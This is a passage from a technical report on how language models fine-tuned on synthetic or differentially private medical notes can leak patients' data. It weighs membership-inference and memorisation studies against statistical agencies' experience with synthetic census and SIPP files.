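Zhao and colleagues left out sampling from a fine-tuned generator, a method that resembles an older technique called distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a "teacher" model on some data, has it answer questions about other data, and trains a "student" model on the answers. Some researchers had recommended this as protection, since the student never has access to the teacher's training data. Here, the generator is the teacher and the target model is the student.

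Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues showed in *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023) how the protection can fail, using a model that sorts small pictures into classes such as birds and ships. One training picture was a red parrot. A teacher trained on it gave slightly different answers to other pictures. For example, it rated reddish pictures of things that were not birds as more bird-like than it would have otherwise. The researchers could tell with 73% accuracy whether the parrot had been in the teacher's training data from its answers to the ten most informative pictures, only two of which showed birds. A student trained on such answers picks up the same bias.

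Something similar could happen with Varga's letter. A generator trained on it might mention ferries a little more often in notes about leukaemia, or link the illness with the antidepressant she takes. The target model would then learn these associations from notes that never mention her.

A student cannot contain more information about the teacher's training data than the teacher's answers do, which is why later processing cannot weaken the privacy guarantee of differentially private synthetic data. But Jagielski and colleagues found that attacking the student worked better than analysing the teacher's answers directly, probably because training combines many faint clues that are hard to combine by hand.

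They also tested simple networks trained on shopping records and Texas hospital stays, and a small language model trained on Wikipedia text. In every case distillation lowered the average risk, but many records were almost as exposed after it as before. For 5% of the records, the attack's accuracy fell by less than eight percentage points on the pictures and less than four on the hospital data. Records that were more exposed in the teacher also tended to be more exposed in the student. When the pictures used to query the teacher included near-duplicates of its training pictures, attacks on those training pictures worked better, so synthetic notes that stay close to particular real ones may carry a similar risk.

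The attacks required a lot of knowledge. The researchers trained at least a hundred models on similar data, and their best attack also required knowing which questions the teacher had answered. The teachers also provided a full list of probabilities with each answer. A generator that writes notes provides only the words, which carry less information per answer, though a hospital can generate as many notes as it likes.

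In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned teacher language models from three families on 5,500 questions and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks. They then trained smaller student models on a separate 5,500, using six kinds of distillation. Of the six, SeqKD comes closest to what a hospital would do with a fine-tuned generator, because it trains the student on text that the teacher has written.

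The students leaked, but much less than the teachers. For the teacher from Meta's OPT family, seven attacks detected an average of 37% of the training examples at a false positive rate of 1%. For its students, the average was about 1.8%, compared with 1% for guessing. The strongest attack had an average AUROC of about 0.68 on the largest students, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 on their teachers. Smaller students leaked less than larger ones.

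SeqKD was the worst method at low false positive rates. On the OPT models, it exposed roughly 3% of the teacher's examples at a false positive rate of 1%, which was 67% more than the other methods did. Zhang and colleagues explain that the teacher had memorised some of its training answers and reproduced them in the student's training data. The student reproduced as much as the teacher did for 11.35% of the examples that a teacher could recite at least in part.

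These averages are reassuring for most patients, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure the risk for each record, as Jagielski and colleagues did. They also found that membership inference worked best on creative writing and open questions, while word-for-word copying was most common in classification and in questions answered from an accompanying text. A hospital that tested its model only for copied passages would miss many of the examples that an insurer could confirm were in the training data.

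The newest evidence comes from the attack model that Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned on their synthetic emails. It is in effect a target model, and the attack compares its probabilities with those of the original model. An insurer with the weights of a hospital's target model could make the same comparison if the hospital had started from a public model. The attack picked out some of the emails that had appeared ten times in the generator's training data, but hardly any that had appeared three times. The three distillation results agree reasonably well, since in all of them a signal reached the second model but was weak for most records. For a patient whose unusual history recurs in many notes, the signal could be strong enough to matter.

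Some kinds of synthetic data behave differently. In *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) compared four ways of training on substitute image data, including distillation and training on images from a diffusion model. The methods differed vastly in how well they protected privacy, and Zhao and Zhang warn that careless testing can create a false sense of safety.

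### Leaks from what the model learned earlier

Akkus, Aghdam and colleagues (2024) found in *Generated Data with Fake Privacy* that fine-tuning on generated data made models leak more than they had before any fine-tuning. This seems at first to contradict the benefit of synthetic text, but the people whose data leaked were in a different position from Varga.

The first part of the study concerned the Enron emails, which are in the public text collection that the developers of the Pythia models used for the original training. Akkus and colleagues gave the largest Pythia model the openings of 2,220 of these emails and had it write the rest. They then fine-tuned three smaller Pythia models on the results. To test a model, they showed it five names with email addresses, then a sixth name, and compared the address that it wrote with the real one. Out of 1,000 attempts, the number of successes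 rose as follows:

| Pythia model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on generated emails |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | 36 | 52 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | 41 | 53 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 48 | 58 |

The addresses belonged to people in the Enron archive, which both the generator and the target models had already trained on, so the generated emails were not a substitute for a new set of private records. The emails contained more than 60,000 pairs of names and addresses, about 30 per email, and Akkus and colleagues think that training on these pairs revived what the models had memorised earlier.

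The rise is probably smaller than it looks. The team chose the training settings that produced the most successes, and counted an address as leaked if it was merely similar to the real one. A model that has learned how companies build addresses from names can produce a similar address without having memorized the real one. The 1,000 emails also seem to have been among the 2,220 whose openings the team gave to the generator, so some details may have reached the model through the generated text.

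Their own check supports this doubt. They repeated the test with invented names and addresses and with OPT models, which had not trained on any emails, and successes still rose by about 40% on some versions of the test. Those models had no earlier memory of the emails to revive, so they either picked up the addresses from the generated emails or learned to turn a name like Kevin Collins into kevin.collins. A held-back group of names, like the control group that Amin and colleagues used, could have distinguished the two explanations.

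In the second part of the study, Akkus and colleagues wrote 64 legal tasks with examples drawn from American court opinions, had Meta's Llama 3 produce thousands more, and fine-tuned the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on them. They tested whether the model's answers revealed which court opinions had been in its original training data. Before the fine-tuning, four attacks did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.53. Afterwards, the best results were 0.73 to 0.87. The team took these from 96 combinations of settings and tested only 200 opinions, so the highest figures are partly luck, but every combination scored above the original model.

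This does not conflict with Zhao and colleagues' result. Their simulated patients were almost certainly absent from the models' earlier training, so any leak had to come from the fine-tuning records. Akkus and colleagues measured leaks of data the models had stored before fine-tuning. Both kinds of leak can occur in one hospital's model. Rewriting the notes or training with DP-SGD can limit what the model reveals about Varga, but neither protects someone whose telephone number or court case was in the public text used to train the original model. To find out whether fine-tuning had made that person's information easier to extract, the hospital would have to run the same extraction tests before and after fine-tuning.

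## What protection costs in accuracy

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the models that leaked less were generally less capable. Statistical agencies face the same trade-off with tables, but they can measure it more directly by running the same analysis on the synthetic and real files and comparing the results.

### How close the SIPP Synthetic Beta comes

Stanley and Totty did this with version 7.0 of the SIPP file. They chose analyses that economists often run on earnings, such as estimates of the pay gap between men and women. For each result they calculated

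relative error = |synthetic result − real result| ÷ |real result|

If the real pay gap is 20% and the synthetic file shows 17%, the relative error is 0.15. The median error was 0.08 for descriptive results, such as averages, medians and counts, and 0.24 for regressions and other models. The median for models falls to 0.12 without one analysis, which followed people's earnings before and after an event connected with disability insurance.

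Researchers often care less about the exact size of an effect than about whether it exists. Stanley and Totty therefore compared the conclusions a researcher would draw from 94 model coefficients, using the usual test of statistical significance.

| What the synthetic file showed | Coefficients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion as the real data | 59 | 63% |
| No significant relationship where the real data have one | 31 | 33% |
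| A significant relationship where the real data have none | 2 | 2% |
| A significant relationship in the opposite direction | 2 | 2% |

Most errors in the synthetic file made real relationships look weaker. The file rarely showed false ones, so researchers should be more cautious about concluding from it that a relationship is absent than that one exists.

The margins of error were less reliable. The synthetic file's 95% confidence intervals were nearly twice as wide as those from the real data, partly because the formula for combining several synthetic copies adds the uncertainty from the simulation. Even so, they contained the real-data estimate only 35% of the time. Intervals that allowed for every source of error would contain it far more often, so much of the remaining error must be bias. If the generator leaves out a relationship, every copy will lack it, so comparing copies cannot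 reveal the omission.

### Synthetic data keeps what its maker modelled

The synthetic file did very well on ordinary regressions that used only its own variables. It did worst when Stanley and Totty merged in outside data, and they found virtually no association between the synthetic results and the real ones. For example, a researcher might add each state's unemployment rate to the records to see whether earnings fall when it rises. The Bureau's generator never used that rate, so the synthetic earnings reflect only the generator's own variables, and the effect of a recession largely disappears.

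Analyses that follow the same person over time also did badly. The Bureau modelled how much people earned each year rather than how much their pay changed. Suppose Ines Varga earned $50,000 one year and $51,000 the next, and the generator misses each figure by up to $5,000. Both synthetic figures are within about 10% of the truth, but the change between them could range from a loss of $9,000 to a gain of $11,000. The models took the previous year's earnings into account, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

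Extreme values caused smaller errors. Medians matched the real data better than means or measures of spread, because a few very high incomes can move a mean and synthesis tends to alter those incomes.

Statisticians call an analysis "congenial" with a synthetic file if it rests on the same assumptions as the generator. A researcher can check this only if the agency describes its models. According to *A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned*, the Census Bureau published a general description of the SIPP models but withheld many details so that nobody could use them to reconstruct the original records or link the file to the public survey. Without those details, users cannot tell which of their results to trust unless they ask for validation.

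Stanley and Totty acknowledge that a synthetic file could be accurate enough to expose people, but in their experience this is "not yet a binding constraint" for surveys with hundreds of variables. They say the Bureau's modelling limited the SIPP file's accuracy well before privacy did. Better modelling could therefore improve the file, and they regard their results as a floor for what synthetic data can achieve. The Bureau designed the method around 2003, and generators built from decision trees have since proved more accurate and easier to use. The comparison also treats the real file as the truth, although people misreport their earnings in surveys.

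A synthetic file with mediocre accuracy can still expose individuals. CTGAN, the neural network generator that revealed one hospital patient's presence almost every time, is among the less accurate generators. Average accuracy does not determine the risk to the most unusual person, so an agency has to measure both.

### Putting risk and accuracy on one map

Agencies compare accuracy and disclosure risk on a risk-utility map, a chart with one on each axis. Each point is a version of a file, and an agency looks for a version with high accuracy and low risk. The scales mean little on their own, so a data custodian cannot decide whether to publish a file just from knowing that its risk is 0.5.

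Little and colleagues translate the scores into something custodians already know, the size of a random sample of real records. The method has three steps:

1. Draw random samples of many sizes from the real file, from 0.1% to 99%, and calculate the accuracy and risk of each.
2. Calculate the same two scores for the synthetic file.
3. Find the sample with the same accuracy, then the sample with the same risk.

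Their accuracy score averages two measures. One compares counts by dividing the smaller by the larger, so 300 widows in the synthetic file against 400 in the real one scores 0.75. The other compares confidence intervals from regressions:

overlap score = ½ × (overlap ÷ width of the real interval + overlap ÷ width of the synthetic interval)

If the real interval runs from 10 to 20 and the synthetic one from 15 to 35, they overlap by 5, and the score is ½ × (5/10 + 5/20), or 0.375.

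The risk score measures how well an intruder can guess a fact about someone, such as whether they have a long-term illness. The intruder knows that the person is in the file, knows three to six other facts about them, such as age, sex and marital status, and bases the guess on the records that match. A score of 0 means that the guess is no better than a random draw from the whole population's answers, and the complete real file scores 1.

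Little and colleagues tested three programs on census records from four countries. Synthpop, developed by Raab and her co-workers, was the most accurate in every country. It builds records one variable at a time, using decision trees. Another program, DataSynthesizer, uses a Bayesian network and can add differential privacy. The table gives the equivalent sample sizes for two of the countries.

| Synthetic file | UK 1991: accuracy | UK 1991: risk | Canada 2011: accuracy | Canada 2011: risk |
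|---|---|---|---|---|
| synthpop | 10–20% | 10–20% | 20–30% | 2–3% |
| DataSynthesizer, no differential privacy | 1–2% | 5–10% | 3–4% | 1–2% |
| DataSynthesizer, ε = 10 | 0.25–0.5% | 5–10% | 0.25–0.5% | under 0.1% |
| DataSynthesizer, ε = 1 | under 0.1% | 0.1–0.25% | 0.1–0.25% | under 0.1% |
| DataSynthesizer, ε = 0.1 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

For Canada, the synthpop file was as accurate as a sample of at least a fifth of the records, but only as risky as a sample of 2% to 3%. For the UK, it was no better than an ordinary sample. Because the program's benefit can vary this much between datasets, a custodian has to run the comparison on its own records.

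The table fairly shows how much accuracy this program loses with differential privacy, but it understates the benefit. In the UK file, switching it on at ε = 10 lowered the accuracy score from 0.643 to 0.536 and the risk score only from 0.440 to 0.424. But the risk score also counts guesses that would be just as good if the person had never been in the data, which differential privacy is not meant to prevent. In Golob and colleagues' tests, such guesses made up most of the attackers' success. The table also makes the samples look safer than they are, as Little and colleagues point out, because a sample contains real people whom someone might recognise.

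### Training a generator with noise

An agency can list the columns of a table and decide which relationships to keep, but free text has no columns to list. Amin and colleagues observe that useful synthetic text has to reproduce many of the patterns that make the records sensitive. Developers mostly apply differential privacy to text in one of two ways.

One is to fine-tune the generator with DP-SGD:

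1. The hospital puts a short label in front of each note, such as the department and the type of letter.
2. It takes a public language model and draws a random batch of notes.
3. For each note it computes the gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change the weights to make that note more probable.
4. It shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed length C until its length is C.
5. It adds the gradients together, adds random noise, and moves the weights a small step in the resulting direction.
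6. After thousands of such steps, it gives the finished generator a label, lets it write a note, and repeats this as often as it likes.

In symbols, each note with gradient g contributes

g × min(1, C ÷ length of g)

and the noise has a standard deviation of σ × C in every direction, where a larger σ gives a smaller ε. Suppose σ is 1 and a batch has 512 notes. If all of them push the weights in one direction, perhaps towards the hospital's usual way of opening a letter, the total push can reach 512 × C and the noise hardly matters. If only Varga's note pushes towards hairy cell leukaemia, the push is at most C, about the size of the noise. Over many steps, a pattern survives if enough notes share it.

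Ponomareva and colleagues consider this the best method when a hospital has plenty of records and computing power. A hospital can also reserve part of its privacy limit for a later selection step. With a total ε of 10, they suggest using about 9 for training and 1 for picking the synthetic notes that most resemble the real ones.

### Letting private records vote

The other method, private evolution, never trains on the notes. A public model proposes texts, and the private notes only vote on which to keep:

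1. The hospital asks the model for a pool of invented notes, several times as many as it needs, using a prompt written from public knowledge.
2. A separate program turns every invented note and every private note into an embedding.
3. Each private note votes for the invented note with the closest embedding.
4. The hospital adds random noise to the vote counts and keeps the invented notes with the most votes.
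5. The model rewrites each survivor several times, and the survivors and their rewrites form the next pool.
6. After about ten rounds, the survivors of the last vote become the synthetic data.

Each private note adds only one vote per round, so a little noise hides it. To protect patients who have several notes, the hospital can scale down their votes so that each patient's total is at most one. Ma and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*, needed noise with a standard deviation of about 3.7 votes to reach ε = 1 with 8,948 private posts. An invented note with 300 votes will easily survive that much noise, but one that only Varga's note voted for will be almost impossible to distinguish from one with no votes.

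Ponomareva and colleagues compare the two methods roughly as follows.

| | Fine-tuning with DP-SGD | Private evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Number of private records | Best above 10,000 | Can work with under 1,000 |
| Privacy limit | Best around ε = 10 | Suits ε below 1 |
| Access to the model | Needs the weights | Needs only replies to prompts |
| Records unlike the model's earlier training text | Copes well | Copes badly |
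| Amount of output | Unlimited | Usually no more texts than private records |

A less common method, differentially private inference, puts groups of private records into many parallel prompts and adds noise as the model generates each word. Every word uses up some of the privacy limit, so at ε = 10 about 1,000 private records yield only about 25 synthetic texts of 200 tokens.

### Scores on familiar text

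Ma and Rajtmajer tested both methods on Reddit posts about poverty and unemployment. They trained a small language model, BERT-small, on each synthetic dataset and measured how often it correctly predicted the next word in real posts. They also tested their own method, which uses a model to summarise a private post in five ways, picks one summary using a noisy score, and has a language model expand it into a new post.

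| Generator and method | ε = 4 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned with DP-SGD | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| GPT-2, Ma and Rajtmajer's method | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, private evolution | 32.2% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Ma and Rajtmajer's method | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| Phi-4, private evolution | 34.6% | 34.5% |
| Phi-4, Ma and Rajtmajer's method | 29.6% | 32.5% |

These results don't show that DP-SGD is useless or that stronger privacy doesn't reduce the other methods' accuracy. GPT-2 is an old and small model, and 8,948 posts is fewer than Ponomareva and colleagues recommend for DP-SGD. Even without privacy protection, the fine-tuned GPT-2 scored only 24.4%.

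Ma and Rajtmajer's method scores highly, but its privacy proof covers only the choice among the five summaries. A model wrote all five from the same private post, so whichever one is chosen describes the person who wrote it. At ε = 1, the noise added to the choice has a standard deviation of 4.8, while the scores lie between 0 and 1. The choice is therefore close to random, but this hardly affects quality because all five summarize the same post.

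Private evolution does have a full guarantee, and its accuracy also stayed the same as ε fell. With Phi-4, it scored higher at ε = 1 than with no noise, where it reached 29.4%. This is probably because the private votes contributed little. Phi-4 already knew how people write about losing a job, and the small model learned this from Phi-4.

PubMed medical abstracts, a common test for these methods, have the same weakness. In *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026), BERT-small predicted 34.6% of next words after training on real abstracts, and came close to that after training on synthetic ones from a new method that steers a public model towards the private data. Ma and Rajtmajer got 35.8% with synthetic PubMed abstracts from private evolution without noise, slightly above the 34.6% for real abstracts, though the two set-ups may differ in detail. If synthetic abstracts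 do as well as real ones, the test cannot measure how much the model learned from the private records.

### Scores on facts the model does not know

*ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) tests models with questions they cannot answer from public knowledge. One dataset describes invented creatures in a world modelled on Pokémon, with questions such as which type a creature called Boreling belongs to. The other consists of news articles from after the model's training, with questions such as who was the match referee for the India–Pakistan cricket match in September 2025. Each dataset has about 200,000 training records. About 200 records support each fact about the creatures, and at least 200 articles support each news answer.

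They also used the same model, Google's Gemma 3, as both generator and target. In many earlier tests, a strong generator wrote text for a weak target model, which could then improve just by imitating a better writer. The table shows the share of questions that the four-billion-parameter version answered correctly.

| Training data | Invented creatures | News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 14.1% |
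| Real records | 96.4% | 70.4% |
| Synthetic, no differential privacy | 92.5% | 65.5% |
| Synthetic, ε = 100 | 3.8% | 25.9% |
| Synthetic, ε = 10 | 2.9% | 19.6% |

The paper's main text gives different figures for the differentially private runs, from 3.9% to 13.7% on the creatures and from 5.8% to 20.6% on the news, but the gap is about as wide with either set of figures. Synthetic text without differential privacy reduced accuracy very little. On the news questions, training on real articles added 56 points to the untrained model's score, ordinary synthetic articles added 51, and synthetic articles at ε = 10 added fewer than six.

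To find where the loss occurred, Liu and colleagues trained the target model directly on the real records with DP-SGD. It did only slightly better than the model trained on synthetic text. Most of the knowledge therefore disappears during the noisy training, before the generator writes anything, and a hospital would not recover much accuracy by using DP-SGD on the target model instead.

Private evolution did even worse. At ε = 10, the one-billion-parameter Gemma model correctly answered 0.2% of the questions about creatures, compared with 1.0% before any training, and 9.2% of the news questions, compared with 9.6%. The votes can only choose among texts that the public model generates, and that model had not been trained on these creatures or events. It generated fluent articles about other creatures and outdated news.

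The synthetic text still resembled the real text. Liu and colleagues measured the similarity with MAUVE, which compares the distributions of embeddings in two collections and approaches 1 when they are alike. Two halves of the real creature articles scored 0.87 against each other. The synthetic articles scored 0.83 without differential privacy and 0.73 at ε = 10, although the share of correct answers had fallen from 92.5% to about 3%. A hospital that checked only the style and topic of its synthetic notes would miss nearly all of the loss of accuracy.

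These tests measure recall, using fairly small models and one public recipe for DP-SGD. A model that drafts discharge letters needs facts, but it also needs much that a public model has already learned, such as how doctors write and what blood pressure tablets do. From differentially private notes, it could learn the layout the hospital uses and its most common abbreviations. It would learn much less about how the hospital treats an unusual illness, which is more likely to be the reason for using private notes.

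### Who bears the loss

Liu and colleagues also sorted the news questions by how many articles supported the answer. A model trained on differentially private synthetic data did better than an untrained one only on questions with about 600 or more supporting articles, roughly 0.3% of the dataset. They suspect that clipping adds to the problem. An unexpected name or number produces a large gradient, and clipping shrinks large gradients most, so the generator learns the common phrasing around a fact better than the fact itself.

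Many conditions at a large hospital would meet a threshold like that, but Varga's would not. If the guarantee covers whole patients, her fourteen notes, which repeat her history, also have to count for about as much as one.

Rare facts are harder to learn even from real data. The model trained on real articles answered 91% of the questions with at least 600 supporting articles, but only 54% of all questions. For facts about creatures that appeared in a single record, the model answered 5.0% of questions after training on the real records, 2.1% after training on ordinary synthetic records, and 0.8% with differential privacy at ε = 10, about the same as with no training. Differential privacy is supposed to have this effect on such facts, but it also means that a hospital would lose whatever it could have learned from its only patient with a disease.

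Differential privacy does not require the loss of facts shared by hundreds of people. At ε = 10, a hospital could publish the number of its patients with a given condition, and the error would almost always be below one. DP-SGD can lose such facts because it spreads the privacy limit over every weight that might matter for any question, whereas the count uses the whole limit on one known question. Liu and colleagues regard closing this gap as the main open problem for differentially private text.

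Some refinements help groups of moderate size. Ponomareva and colleagues describe sorting similar synthetic texts into clusters and counting the votes for each cluster, so that the total stands out from the noise. Clustering also blurs the differences within each cluster, so Varga's note might count as a vote for blood cancers in general. The hospital could use labels to request extra notes about a rare illness, but these would repeat the little that the generator had learned.

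Accuracy may also be lower for patients with long histories. Differentially private generators tend to write texts shorter than the real ones, and most research has covered only texts of up to a few hundred tokens. Ponomareva and colleagues think the shortening probably has the same cause as the other losses, which is that clipping and noise affect unusual examples most.

Privacy-aware rewriting adds no noise, but patients with rare illnesses lose out there too, because the method replaces distinctive details on purpose.

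Protection also reduces accuracy for people who ask new questions. A SIPP user whose question fell outside the Bureau's models could send the code for validation and get an answer from the real data. But a doctor who asks the hospital's target model about something the synthetic notes left out gets a fluent reply, with no sign that the notes didn't cover it. To fill the gap, the hospital would have to go back to the real notes and use more of its privacy limit.

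The size of these losses in medicine is mostly unknown. *SynBench* (2025), a comparison of differentially private text methods, notes a lack of tests on realistic data from the high-stakes areas where synthetic text would be most valuable. A hospital can run its own test, but it needs to score common and rare conditions separately. If 2% of its letters concern rare illnesses and the model gets them all wrong, the overall score falls by at most two points.

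## Does the census record predict how fine-tuned models leak?

Few medical studies show what a model fine-tuned on synthetic notes will reveal. Statistical agencies have published protected records for decades, attacked some of their own releases and measured how much accuracy the protection removed. Their experience, together with attacks on synthetic tables, supports five predictions that can be checked against studies of models and synthetic text.

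| Prediction | Evidence from tables | Evidence from text and models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual people leak first | The attack on the 2010 census was right 95% of the time about people who differed from their neighbours | The strangest text in the tests by Meeus and colleagues leaked most from the model and least from its synthetic text | Partly borne out |
| Deleting identifiers is not enough | The 2010 tables had no names, and Abowd and colleagues attached names by block, sex and age | Zhao and colleagues removed identifiers, and Qwen still ranked 87% of the planted drugs first | Borne out |
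| Fidelity and risk rise together | The most accurate program tested by Little and colleagues was also the riskiest on British and Canadian records | Models that leaked more were generally more capable, but privacy-aware rewriting cut the leak at little cost | Partly borne out |
| Relationships nobody modelled are lost | Stanley and Totty merged outside data into the SIPP file and found almost no link to the real results | Ordinary synthetic text preserved nearly all the facts that Liu and colleagues tested, though nobody had listed them | Contradicted |
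| Passing today's tests does not guarantee passing tomorrow's | The Census Bureau's own later attack rebuilt records from the tables it had approved in 2010 | Mitchell and colleagues detected 32.7% of one kind of planted email where an older test detected 1.5% | Borne out |

### Where the predictions hold

Removing names fails in both fields because the remaining details, such as a census block and an age or a list of diagnoses, can identify one person.

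Tests go out of date because attackers improve while a release stays the same. Jarmin and colleagues quote a state demographer who said that people could already build a file of individual records from past census tables, but that doing so was "just a pain in the neck".

Tests of language models become outdated faster. Mitchell and colleagues surpassed the word-pair test little more than a year after it appeared. They also showed that the choice of canary can hide a leak. They trained a small Gemma model with DP-SGD, but added so little noise that the formal guarantee was meaningless, and planted each canary only once. They treated a leak as worrying if an attack could detect 75% of the planted canaries while wrongly flagging 25% of those that weren't planted. Only the emails they generated with a language model revealed a leak that large, so an auditor using any of the older kinds of canary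 would have approved the model.

Tests for copied text have a similar weakness. Most have the model write its most likely continuation and check whether it exactly matches the training text. Chen and Shokri (2026) report in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* that these tests leave about 90% of partly memorised training text unexamined, even though a model may have memorised almost every token of it.

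### Where they hold only in part

Unusual people stand out in a census table because their answers fill cells that would otherwise be empty. A language model also has to store something specific about text it cannot predict, but its capacity to do so depends on the training method. Mitchell and colleagues varied the LoRA rank, which sets how many additional weights the model can adjust. At rank 4, a small Gemma model best memorised canaries that read like ordinary emails. At rank 64, it best memorised emails that began normally and then broke down into nonsense. When the team trained all the weights, ten copies of a string of random tokens were enough for the attack to recognise it perfectly.

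Who is most exposed also depends on what the hospital releases. Sun and colleagues found that in synthetic text, randomly chosen records were about as exposed as unusual ones. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning text tended to be more exposed when it resembled the model's original training data. They fine-tuned a Pythia model with differential privacy on either familiar text, such as books, code and emails, or unfamiliar text, such as German Wikipedia articles. At ε = 8, their strongest attack had an average AUROC of 0.78 on the familiar text and 0.73 on the unfamiliar text.

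That gap is small, and the test probably favoured the attacker. At ε = 0.1, differential privacy limits the AUROC to about 0.53, or 0.55 if replacing one record with another counts as two changes. Yet the attack averaged 0.64 on familiar text at that setting and reached 0.80 in one case, so something other than the model's memory of the records must have helped.

The best-supported reading is that text leaks most about people like Ines Varga, whose notes combine standard prose with a few unusual details.

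The link between fidelity and risk is clearest within a single training method. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, trained models at a fixed ε with many combinations of batch size, number of training steps and learning rate. Raising any of the three tended to make a model memorise more, so tuning them for better predictions usually reduced privacy somewhat.

The link between accuracy and leakage is looser across methods. Marek and colleagues compared two models that predicted programming code equally well. The attack had an AUROC of 0.60 against the model trained with LoRA and 0.83 against the one with all its weights trained. Table generators differ in the same way. CTGAN, for example, had mediocre accuracy but leaked seriously.

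### Where the prediction fails

The Census Bureau's staff chose what each model in the SIPP chain would include, and the synthetic file lacked most of what they left out. A fine-tuned generator trains on every word of the notes, so nobody makes that choice. If it is trained with differential privacy, it still loses facts that too few records share, whether or not anyone thought of them in advance.

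The prediction probably does hold for generators that work from statistics, like the one Lin and colleagues used to invent clients for case notes, because somebody has to choose the statistics. The SIPP file did worst when it was merged with outside data, and nobody appears to have tested this for text. A researcher could link synthetic notes to local air pollution data and check whether asthma attacks still rise on the same days as in the real notes.

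### No list of sensitive variables

One argument against relying on the agencies' experience is that a census record has a fixed set of fields, so staff can list the combinations that would expose someone. Jarmin and colleagues give the example of a release showing that all ten 43-year-old Asian Hispanic men in one postal area have cancer. The release exposes all ten men, but an agency can find such a group by counting.

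Notes have no columns to count. Varga's job might appear as "ferry pilot", as "works on the boats", or in a remark that she missed an appointment because of fog in the harbour. Even if a list of sensitive variables included her occupation, a program that searches for job titles would miss the remark about fog.

### One person in many notes

The census has one record per person, while a hospital archive may have dozens per person, many of them repeating each other with small changes. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much inexact copies add to memorisation. They planted 100-token passages, along with altered copies of each, in the training data of four language models, then worked out how many exact copies would have made each passage equally easy to detect.

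A copy with ten of its 100 tokens replaced had 0.60 to 0.65 of the effect of an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced still had 0.13 to 0.19. A copy with a random token inserted after every 20 tokens still had 0.83 of the effect.

Suppose Varga's medical history appears in 14 notes, and 13 of them differ from the first in a tenth of their tokens. At 0.6 each, the altered copies and the original count for

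1 + 13 × 0.6 = 8.8

exact copies. In the Enron experiments, three copies of an email left hardly any trace in the synthetic text, while ten left a clear one. A hospital that removed only exact duplicates before training would leave all 14 notes in place. The calculation is rough, because Shilov and colleagues worked with small models and continued their general training instead of fine-tuning them on a private archive.

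They also found that memorisation depended much more on shared words than on shared meaning. Altered copies that kept the meaning added only slightly more memorisation than copies that did not. Rewriting may therefore protect patients mainly by changing the words, which is difficult for details that have only one usual name, such as hairy cell leukaemia.

A hospital may be able to identify the passages at risk before fine-tuning. The classifiers in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) predicted which passages a model would memorise, with an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.999. In datasets with many repeated passages, the number of exact and near copies explained most of the memorisation.

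Small changes in wording also weaken Goldfish, the training method that ignores some tokens. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open multilingual model, explains that whether Goldfish ignores a token depends on the 50 tokens before it. Changing one word among those 50 tokens can change the result, so the model may train on a token in one of Varga's notes that it ignored in another.

Repeated notes can also spoil the test for leaks. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that a passage cannot serve as a control if the training data contain a near copy of it. If a hospital runs the audit that Amin and colleagues designed and splits its archive at random by note, some of Varga's notes will go into the training half and others into the held-out half. A real leak of her history will then look like a coincidence, so the hospital has to split the archive by patient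 instead.

### Reciting a note and answering questions about it

An attacker can read every value in a table, but can get from a model only what a particular prompt brings out, and different prompts can give different results. *Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy* fine-tuned models on invented biographies that included personal details, trained them to follow instructions, and then tried several ways of extracting the details. Models that had memorised more of the biographies word for word did not necessarily leak more in conversation. The details were easier to extract from models that were better at working with what they had learned, even when those models were smaller. Some kinds of personal detail were also easier to extract than others.

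*FictionalQA* (2025) reports a similar split in experiments with documents about invented events. Models did not always memorise exact text in the same conditions in which they learned the facts. Zhao and colleagues' results also fit, since their two tests agreed well overall but poorly among the methods that leaked most.

These results weaken the assumption that smaller fine-tuned models leak less, as simpler generators usually do with tables. A hospital that chooses a smaller model for safety and checks only whether it recites notes could miss that the model answers questions about Varga correctly.

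### What a language model brings with it

Staff fit a regression to people's answers, so everything useful in it comes from people it might expose. An agency that leaves out its real records can therefore produce only crude files for testing code. A language model can already write a passable discharge letter, so a hospital can get some useful training data without any risk to its patients. This advantage shrinks when the hospital needs knowledge that is not public, as Liu and colleagues showed with invented creatures.

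Models can also leak data from their earlier training. After Marek and colleagues fine-tuned their models with differential privacy, the models could still recite most of the passages they had memorised in their original training.

A capable rewriting model can also recognise a distinctive detail, which a regression cannot. With tables, people have to notice such details, as Raab did when she removed three fishers from the Edinburgh records. Such a model can check every record, which is the best reason to expect that synthetic text could protect people better than we would predict from the agencies' methods.

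But rewriting can introduce errors. One of the planted records that Zhao and colleagues examined closely listed a pack with seven oestrogen tablets of 0.01 mg and 84 of 0.03 mg. Qwen3.5-4B's privacy-aware rewrite turned the seven tablets into a dose of 7 mg, more than 200 times too high. It also turned a failed early pregnancy into a "vesicular birth defect". A target model could learn such mistakes, and a test that counts leaked drug names would not detect them.

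### Questions without end

People can analyse a published synthetic table for as long as they like, just as they can keep questioning a deployed model, so it matters less than it seems that the table never changes. The privacy loss grows only if each answer uses the real records again.

Bailie describes a service of that kind, the Australian Bureau of Statistics' TableBuilder, in which users design their own tables and each new table adds to the total privacy loss. A fine-tuned model does not access the records when it answers, so its answers cannot reveal more about the patients than its weights contain.

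Agencies can check for leaks more easily, since staff can look through a table before they publish it, while a hospital may learn of a leak only after a user has asked a question that triggers it.

### The same ε, different leaks

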